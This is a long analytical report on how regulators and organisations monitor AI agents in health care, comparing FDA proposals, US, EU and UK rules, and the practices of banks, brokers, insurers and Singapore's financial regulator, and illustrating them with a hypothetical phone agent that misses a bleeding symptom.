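The paper's two axes are autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output. In the examples Innolitics summarises, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising a patient on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only provides information. At the autonomous end, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

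When a phone agent gives a caller an instruction, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it any less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and become more directive, so the FDA would assess how realistic conversations develop. The agency would also count both too little urgency and too much as errors, so an agent that sent every caller to the emergency department would fail.

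For monitoring after sale, the FDA describes three options:

- Periodic re-benchmarking repeats the tests the device passed before sale and compares the results with the original thresholds.
- Sample-based review has independent clinicians assess some of the device's real inputs and outputs.
- Drift monitoring looks for a decline in performance over time.

Hospitals already have reasons to do all three, but the paper would leave the phone agent's vendor unsure whether monitoring twenty calls a day is plenty or far too little. Covington notes that the FDA says monitoring could increase with risk but doesn't say what it would expect at any point on the two axes. The agency also asks who should do the monitoring, and Arnold & Porter list clinicians, hospitals and professional societies among the candidates, along with the makers.

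The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring, Innolitics reports. According to the paper, a language model acting as an expert grader in tests before sale should meet the same expectations of independence as a human grader. Independence helps, but it may not fix the problem with omissions that Fox and colleagues found. An FDA policy would also need to require evidence that the grader catches the failures that matter.

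#### Models from other companies

A device maker has to show that its finished product is safe, even if another company supplies the underlying model. To make that easier, the FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model supplier would confidentially give the agency information such as known failures in health care, whether logs are available and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA is concerned that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

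A confidential file would also help the FDA more than it would help a hospital, which would still need a contract clause requiring notice of model changes.

#### Agents

The FDA proposes ten areas of testing before sale, including one specifically for agents. It covers whether the agent plans within safe limits, detects tool failures and stops to involve a person before doing anything irreversible. The agency separately asks whether agents need extra oversight because they take several steps with fewer chances for human review.

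A stop before irreversible actions would protect patients from an agent that cancels a prescription. It wouldn't help with a missed handover, because the agent just asks its next question, which wouldn't trigger the stop. Another of the ten tests is more relevant to that failure. It checks whether the agent recognises emergencies and escalates them in time.

### More monitoring for less certainty before sale

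The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a study done months before launch tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also says the cost of these studies can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.

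The argument holds for accents, noisy rooms and updated models, which tests before sale can't fully reproduce. It is much weaker for predictable emergencies. If the phone agent passes all 300 emergency conversations in its vendor's test, it could still be missing up to about 1% of such emergencies, by the rule of three. Passing 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%.

If 26 calls a day need an immediate transfer, a 1% miss rate means one missed emergency about every four days. Nurses who listened to 200 random calls a day would hear one about every six months, and in that time about 50 patients would go without help. Checking every call that an automated judge flags could reveal the fault within days, but takes about 36 hours of nursing time a day. Grading the extra 2,700 test conversations would take 450 hours once, which is less than two weeks of those checks. The FDA should therefore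 be more willing to accept uncertainty about conditions that tests can't recreate than about known emergencies.

The trade also depends on whether the FDA can require manufacturers to keep monitoring and can quickly restrict devices that perform badly. If it can't do both, patients bear the additional uncertainty and get little in return. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation expert Lenz (2026) says the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* goes further, saying the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

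Lenz also doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Existing guidance lets the agency authorise some devices while makers gather more data on their effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

### Opposing views on the FDA's approach

More than 500 comments arrived, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the view of a business lobby whose members include device makers and model suppliers. Some of the disagreement was already apparent after an FDA meeting in November 2024, when the device makers' lobby AdvaMed and the American College of Radiology took opposite sides on whether the agency's existing tools were sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative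 AI*).

| Question | One view | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Is software riskier because patients use it directly? | Possibly, since patients may be less able to judge an answer (the FDA's paper) | No, the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision (Chamber) |
| How should makers test it? | With shared benchmarks, like a common exam, so that reviewers can compare products (Innolitics) | On the specific tasks each product performs, without claims of general "competency" (Chamber) |
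| Are the FDA's existing tools enough? | Yes, both before and after sale (AdvaMed) | No, the agency needs to update its pathways (American College of Radiology) |

The Chamber reasonably argues that a tool that collects patients' questions for a future visit is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today. But the phone agent would rank as high risk under the Chamber's test, because no qualified person checks its words before the patient acts on them.

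The Chamber also worries that companies will design products to fall just below a category boundary. The boundary companies have the most reason to avoid already exists in the definition of a device. A vendor might escape device regulation altogether by removing one sentence about emergency care from its marketing, even though its agent would still answer the same calls from the same patients.

The FDA may take years to issue any formal policy. Rick Abramson, who leads the agency's digital health centre, told the health news outlet STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but did not issue the resulting final guidance on change control plans until December 2024.

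Two other efforts could affect monitoring sooner. ECRI (2026) announced in December that the FDA had hired it to build a public monitoring tool for AI-enabled devices and to test some devices itself. The tool will use 12 months of performance data from hospitals, and recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start only after recruitment ends, the results will come in 2028 at the earliest, and they will cover only devices.

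Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a discussion draft that would define which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal health IT office oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The draft would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. A clear boundary would help vendors and hospitals, but the draft is several steps from becoming law.

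### Federal duties on hospitals and records companies

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must run a continuing quality programme that covers contracted services and tracks medical errors and harm. A hospital's governing body must also make sure that contracted services are safe and effective. These conditions don't mention AI or set a number of calls to review, but an inspector could reasonably ask how a hospital knows that its phone agent is safe, and relying on the vendor's word would be a poor answer. An independent doctor's office doesn't have to meet these conditions.

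A non-discrimination rule under the Affordable Care Act covers tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, organisations that receive federal health funding have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty is ongoing, but the rule doesn't require hospitals to measure error rates for each group.

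The rule fits the phone agent badly because an agent that mishears Spanish speakers might not use national origin as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but it does not specifically require the hospital to compare results by language.

Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified records software have had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply and tell users how, and how often, they check that a tool remains valid and fair. A hospital that buys its agent from another company may get none of this information. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed removing the disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

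### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission inspects and accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven parts, including ongoing quality monitoring, checks for bias and confidential reporting of AI safety events. It recommends closer monitoring of tools that influence clinical decisions. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification in 2026.

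The guidance covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones, so it applies to agents that device law does not cover. A hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. If the Joint Commission made it an accreditation standard, ignoring it would put that accreditation at risk, and many hospitals rely on accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. A voluntary certificate will probably attract the hospitals that already monitor their tools well.

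### State laws

California has one of the few state laws that expressly require monitoring, but it applies to insurers. Since January 2025, a health insurer that uses AI to decide whether care is medically necessary must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and revise it to improve accuracy. A licensed clinician must make any decision to deny care on medical grounds. The law doesn't define "periodically", so an insurer could probably argue that one review a year is enough.

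Most state rules for hospitals and clinicians concern disclosure or review of individual outputs. A second California law requires a provider to tell patients when generative AI produces a message about their health, and how to reach a person. On a phone call, the agent must disclose the use of AI at the start and the end. These disclosures don't tell patients whether anyone checks the agent's work. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has reviewed and administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills. In Texas, a clinician who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates.

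The monitoring terms of Utah's prescription pilot are much more specific, but they come from an agreement with one company and don't bind other vendors.

### The European Union

The EU's device regulation already requires monitoring that US law mostly doesn't. A device maker must gather data about its product "actively and systematically" throughout the product's life, following a written plan with indicators and thresholds. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or unexpected serious deterioration within 10, and a serious threat to public health within 2. Serious incidents include events that might have led to serious harm. If the phone agent were a device in the EU, its vendor would have to report the missed mention of tar-like stools even if the man was fine.

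More agents are also likely to face outside assessment in Europe. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least the second-lowest of the EU's risk classes for medical devices, where an independent body must assess it before sale. Appointment software usually isn't a medical device because it has no medical purpose.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, and two groups matter most in health care. One consists of AI in devices that need an independent assessment. The other is a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services. The act requires several kinds of monitoring:

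- The system must record events automatically, and both the maker and the hospital must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- The maker must run a monitoring system after sale, based on a written plan.
- The hospital must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.
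- The maker must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten after a death.

The third duty is the most important change for hospitals, because the device regulation puts nearly all the work on makers. But the duty will achieve little if the maker's instructions are no more specific than "monitor performance regularly".

None of these duties applied at the end of 2026, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in devices. Systems on sale by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Vendors and regulators will probably disagree about which change was significant when an agent changes every month.

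The AI Act is designed to avoid duplicating the device rules. A device maker can combine its two monitoring plans, and it doesn't have to report an injury under the AI Act if it has already done so under device law. For devices, the act's own incident reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed going further, so that most of the act's duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to devices. Device makers would welcome a single set of rules, but hospitals could lose their explicit duty to monitor unless lawmakers add it to the device regulation.

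### The United Kingdom

Great Britain tightened its device surveillance rules in June 2025. Makers must have a surveillance plan and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days. Deaths and public health threats have the same shorter deadlines as in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.

British authorities also treat some documentation agents more strictly than US authorities do. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes says that a product using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. A manufacturer could therefore have surveillance duties for a scribe in Britain but not for the same scribe in the US.

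Software that isn't a medical device can still fall under England's two clinical safety standards, which require the hazard logs and clinical safety officers described earlier. The standards cover health IT that could affect patient care, and staff must keep the hazard log up to date while the system is in use. Of the rules considered here, these come closest to regulating an agent by its possible effects on patients, whatever its legal category.

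The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) advises departments to have a monitoring plan before they start using a tool. The advice isn't legally binding, but a hospital that ignored it might struggle to justify doing so after a missed diagnosis.

### Is monitoring really required?

Vendors of monitoring software sometimes tell hospitals that the law requires monitoring. A good way to test that claim is to check whether any law requires monitoring of an agent that books appointments for an independent US doctor's office.

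The FDA's incident reports and change plans don't apply to the office's scheduling agent, because Congress excluded appointment software from the device definition. When the government issued the rule on clinical decision tools, it said the rule doesn't cover scheduling tools. The health IT rules don't apply because the agent doesn't come with certified records software, and Medicare's hospital conditions don't apply because the office isn't a hospital. California's disclosure law exempts messages about appointments. The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, and the EU wouldn't class the agent as high-risk.

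General law still applies, including the ban on discrimination, HIPAA's rule on activity logs, and liability for negligence. But no rule specifically requires anyone to listen to calls, count errors or report them.

Suppose a caller tells this agent that he needs an earlier appointment because his chest hurts, and the agent offers him an appointment on Thursday. This mistake is as dangerous as any the post-discharge agent could make. But if the agent that took the call is meant only to book visits, the vendor can argue that no device failed, and the office doesn't have to report the error to any agency.

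The rules cover a US hospital's documentation agent only slightly better. If the agent leaves a blood thinner out of a discharge summary it drafts, the hospital's quality programme should catch the error, and the doctor who signed the summary is responsible for it. The agent is probably not a medical device, so the vendor may never have to report the fault to the FDA or to its other customers.

So the claim is largely true for device makers in Europe. In the US, device makers must report the serious problems they learn about, but the law rarely specifies how actively they must look for them. A US hospital that wants specific monitoring of administrative and documentation agents has to write it into the contract.

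The table shows how the main rules stood at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Which agents | What it requires | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Device makers and hospitals | Devices | Report deaths and serious injuries. Makers also report dangerous malfunctions | Makers: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent. Hospitals: 10 working days | In force |
| US change control plan | Makers that choose to have one | Devices | Test each planned change as agreed with the FDA | Before release | Optional |
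| FDA discussion paper | Nobody | Generative AI devices | Suggests repeat tests, clinician review and drift checks | None | For comment only |
| Medicare hospital conditions | Hospitals in Medicare | Any used in hospital services, without naming AI | Track errors and harm, including in contracted services | Continuous | In force |
| US rule on clinical decision tools | Organisations with federal health money | Those that support clinical decisions | Find tools that use factors such as race or age, and reduce the risk of bias | Continuous since May 2025 | In force |
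| US health IT certification | Makers of certified records software | Predictive tools they supply | Manage risks and disclose how they check validity and fairness | Since January 2025 | Government proposed removing the disclosures in December 2025 |
| California insurance law | Health insurers | Those used to judge medical necessity | Review performance and outcomes | "Periodically" | In force |
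| Joint Commission guidance | Nobody | All health care AI | Recommends monitoring based on risk, and confidential reports | None | Voluntary |
| EU device regulation | Device makers | Devices | Collect data actively and report serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a public health threat | In force |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Many devices and some listed uses | Keep logs, monitor use and report serious incidents | Incidents: usually 15 days | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
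| British device surveillance rules | Device makers | Devices, probably including many AI scribes | Follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a public health threat | In force since June 2025 |
| England's clinical safety standards | Vendors and NHS organisations | Health IT that could affect care | Keep a hazard log and a safety case | Continuous | In force |
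| UK radiologists' guidance | Nobody | Imaging AI | Recommends a monitoring plan | Before first use | Voluntary |

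## How do other regulated sectors monitor AI?

US banks have had written guidance on monitoring their models since 2011, and government examiners visit to ask how they follow it. Banks developed their monitoring methods for models that forecast numbers, such as the share of borrowers who will default. US regulators revised the guidance in April 2026 but left out AI agents. Supervisors of brokers and insurers have also set out what they expect from firms that use AI, mostly without making new rules. Hospitals could copy several of these practices, but patients may be less likely to notice that an agent missed a symptom than bank customers are to notice missing money.

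### Model risk management

Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or makes a bad decision because a model is wrong or because someone misuses it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on it in 2011. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. Its four main practices survive in the current version:

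- Inventory: the bank lists every model it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risks.
- Validation: experts with enough independence to be objective test the model's design and results, normally before anyone uses it.
- Ongoing monitoring: staff check that the model still works as customers, products and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis: staff compare the model's output with what happened.

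Suppose a model forecasts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 260 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would usually fall within about 28 of the forecast, so 260 would point to a fault in the model. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the staff have to work out whether the gap comes from a faulty model or from the economy.

The phone agent doesn't produce a number like that, but each time it ends a call without involving a nurse, it is in effect predicting that the patient didn't need one. The hospital's weekly review of readmissions tests that prediction, though less reliably than the bank can test its own. The bank knows which borrowers have stopped paying, but the hospital's count can miss patients who go to a different hospital and include patients who return for reasons no call could have revealed.

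The guidance also asks for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. Standing is easy to overlook in a hospital, but a governance team that reads every trace could still achieve little if it can't overrule the executive who bought the agent.

Banks are expected to do the same work for models they buy as for models they build. A vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still learn how the model works, monitor it and compare its output with actual outcomes.

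### The 2026 revision leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model. It also says that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering.

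A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not an agent that discusses loans with customers. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to the excluded tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

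The exclusion is understandable, since a model is much easier to validate if it gives the same answer every time and changes only when the bank changes it. But the exclusion left banks with the least guidance on the systems most likely to act without a person's approval.

AI came up in every US bank examination, according to one source in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026. Examiners asked about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches" that turn a system off. By October, they were also asking how banks approve, monitor and audit AI agents' actions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither says how well the banks answered.

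### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework sets no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but banks can now see what an examiner may ask.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the strength of a bank's controls should depend on what could go wrong, whether the bank could undo it and how independently the system acts. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says the top of the framework's four risk tiers is for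 systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. By that logic, even a technically simple phone agent would belong in the top tier if it decides whether a patient speaks to a nurse.

According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the framework also says that a system can do harm while running normally in the technical sense. It suggests rate limits, which cap how much an agent can do in a given time, and circuit breakers, which stop the agent automatically when something looks wrong. If a bank limits a payment agent to $10,000 an hour and takes three hours to notice a fault, the agent can misdirect at most about $30,000.

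A circuit breaker could work for the phone agent too. The agent normally hands over 4% of its 10,000 daily calls, so the breaker could pause it after 300 calls in a row without a handover. If every call had the same chance of a handover, this would cause a false alarm about once every year and a half. The breaker would catch a broken transfer line on the day the line failed. But it wouldn't have caught the edit that made the agent miss bleeding symptoms, because the agent was still handing over other calls.

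Two other suggestions for banks would also suit hospitals. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that validating a system once may not be enough if its prompts or underlying model can change. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says that banks should consider keeping records that let them reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures to reverse harmful ones. Repeated validation and record-keeping apply fully to a phone agent, but a hospital can't reverse a missed warning after the patient has bled.

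### What FINRA expects of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers trends in generative AI and, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), discusses monitoring in much more detail than the previous year's report. It describes firms keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias.

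A broker that followed FINRA's description could tell whether an agent's behaviour changed after a model update, but a hospital that logged only what HIPAA requires might not.

FINRA also discussed agents as a separate topic for the first time. Its concerns include agents that act without a person's approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once a system can act. This is a law firm's interpretation, but it is plausible because brokers already have to supervise their staff and keep business communications for at least three years. FINRA can therefore ask how an agent fits into those arrangements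 without writing a new rule.

### What Singapore expects

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, explicitly including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

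Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that an inventory entry under the draft would record a system's purpose, data, dependencies, risk rating and validation status, and who is responsible for it.

The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that risk assessments must consider how much autonomy a system has. For low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, a basic policy is enough. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that a bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside company's AI if the bank can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

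Institutions have until October 2027 to set up oversight and inventories, and until October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing and monitoring. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. A lot could change before then, so the guidelines are better evidence of MAS's expectations than of current practice at banks.

In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a separate proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which covers agents' actions as they happen. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* describes checkpoints that confirm that an agent is registered and find the controls that apply to its proposed action. One use is payments within limits the customer has set. If a customer lets an agent pay electricity bills of up to $200, for example, the software would block a payment of $2,000. Rahmat Lim & Partners'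 *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls SAFR an industry-developed framework, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance.

These checks need a proposed action to inspect, and a phone agent that misses a symptom doesn't propose one. A vendor could solve this by requiring approval to end a call. Before the agent said goodbye, separate software would check the transcript for symptoms and keep the call open if any of them required a nurse.

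### Insurance supervision

US states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which applies in a state only once that state issues it. About half the states had done so by late 2025. The bulletin mostly explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. Under it, regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme that includes testing and checks for drift, and to seek audit rights in its contracts with AI vendors. The bulletin also lists the documents a regulator may request.

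The NAIC has also been developing an evaluation tool to help examiners use these powers. It is a set of questions about where an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry the most risk and what data they rely on. A group of states agreed to pilot it in 2026. The tool should make it harder for an insurer to have a well-written policy without knowing how many systems it covers. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate or the number of decisions an insurer should review.

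Insurers can also have trouble learning about their mistakes. Unlike the phone agent's patient, a customer whose claim is wrongly refused receives a letter. But few patients appeal, judging by the figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, so an insurer that relies on appeals will miss most of its errors. A later payment also can't make up for the weeks of rehabilitation a patient missed.

### What companies have published

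Klarna, a Swedish bank, said in February 2024 that its AI customer service assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries are a useful measure because customers with unsolved problems tend to ask again, and the bank can count them without grading conversations. But in 2025, Klarna's chief executive said that its focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. The earlier averages were evidently not enough to judge the quality of the service.

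Repeat calls would be a risky measure for a phone agent. A patient wrongly told not to worry has no reason to call back, so a fall in repeat calls could mean better advice or more false reassurance.

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, contributed a case study to an industry toolkit released by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). The bank tracks all its AI models in a central repository and assesses how much harm each use could do, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). The newspaper's example is CodeBuddy, which helps the bank's programmers write code. The article reports no error rates, and programmers can test code before they use it, so the example is weak evidence about agents that deal with customers.

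### A wrong payment and a missed symptom

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to pay a plumber $480, and the agent sends $4,800. Suppose also that a patient tells a health care phone agent that his stools look like tar, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, and the agent asks about his appetite instead.

Software can compare the amount in the bank's records with the customer's request. If nobody at the bank notices the error, the customer probably will when she checks her balance. US rules generally give her 60 days after her statement to report it. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If the bank can't recover the extra $4,320 from the plumber, the bank bears the loss. The customer could still suffer if her rent payment failed while the money was missing.

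The rules are less clear when the agent belongs to another company. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the US research organisation FinRegLab, says that responsibility for errors and disputes needs to be clarified as people start to shop through agents. US lawmakers have raised concerns about reports of outside agents taking unauthorised actions in customers' accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

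The man on the blood thinner has nothing like a bank balance that would show him the mistake. He thinks the call went well, and unless a nurse happens to listen to it, the first sign of trouble may be a serious bleed, which a refund can't undo.

The table compares the sectors in the US.

| Question | Banks and brokers | Insurers | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks independently? | Validation staff and internal auditors, then government examiners | The insurer's own reviewers, then state examiners | A governance team, if the hospital has one. No examiner routinely tests its agents |
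| What do they log? | Every transaction. FINRA also describes logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | Claims decisions, and documents about AI that regulators may request | Who opened patient records. The rest depends largely on the contract |
| How fast do they learn the outcome? | Within days or weeks for most payments, and years for some loans | Within weeks if the customer appeals, and often never if not | Often never, unless someone links the call to a later admission |
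| Can they reverse an error? | Usually, with money | They can pay a claim late, but can't undo delayed care | Only if someone reaches the patient in time |
| Whom must they tell? | The customer who disputes a payment. Banks must also report major computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours | The customer whose claim they refuse, and regulators who ask | Often nobody outside the hospital, unless device or state reporting rules apply |

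### What hospitals can borrow

When a bank misses money laundering, nobody involved is likely to complain, so the error resembles a missed symptom more closely than a wrong payment does. Banks use software that scores transactions and sends those above a threshold to an investigator. To find what the software misses, investigators also review a sample of transactions that scored just below the threshold.

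A hospital could do the same with an automated judge that scores calls. If the judge missed two serious problems a day, both among the 200 calls that scored just below its threshold that day, nurses who reviewed 300 such calls would find about three missed problems. If they instead reviewed 300 calls chosen at random from all those the judge didn't flag, they would have only about a 6% chance of finding even one. The method works only when the judge is nearly right. Nurses would still need a random sample to find problems in calls that scored very low, which could include one where a patient used a phrase such as "looks like tar".

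Hospitals could also give patients something like a bank statement. After each call, the vendor could text the patient a secure link to a short list of the symptoms the agent had recorded, with a number to call if anything was missing. Thirty patients had their bleeding symptoms missed before anyone noticed. If each had even a 10% chance of spotting the omission and calling, there would have been a 96% chance of hearing from at least one of them. Some patients won't read the list, and others won't realise that an omission matters, so the text should also name the symptoms that need urgent care. But only the patient knows what he meant to say, and the list would give him a chance to correct the record.

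FINRA's approach to logs should also transfer well, as long as the hospital limits who can read them.

Hospitals can't tolerate errors in the way banks can. If a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a day and gets two wrong, at an average cost of $200 each, the bank loses $400 a day and could sensibly decide that refunds are cheaper than more reviewers. A hospital whose agent missed two emergencies a day couldn't make the same calculation, because the errors would harm patients and a refund wouldn't undo that harm. Its threshold for pausing an agent should be much lower, even though its evidence will usually be worse.

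A hospital also cannot copy the role of the bank examiner. A bank's monitoring staff can tell a reluctant executive that a government official will ask about the agent at the next examination. Under the framework's approach, the official could also ask whether the bank's reviewers have enough time and authority to stop the agent. The closest equivalent for most US hospitals is an accreditation visit about every three years, and the Joint Commission's guidance on AI is still voluntary. A large hospital could have its internal auditors ask the same questions every year and report to the board, but they would have only the power over the vendor that the contract gave them.
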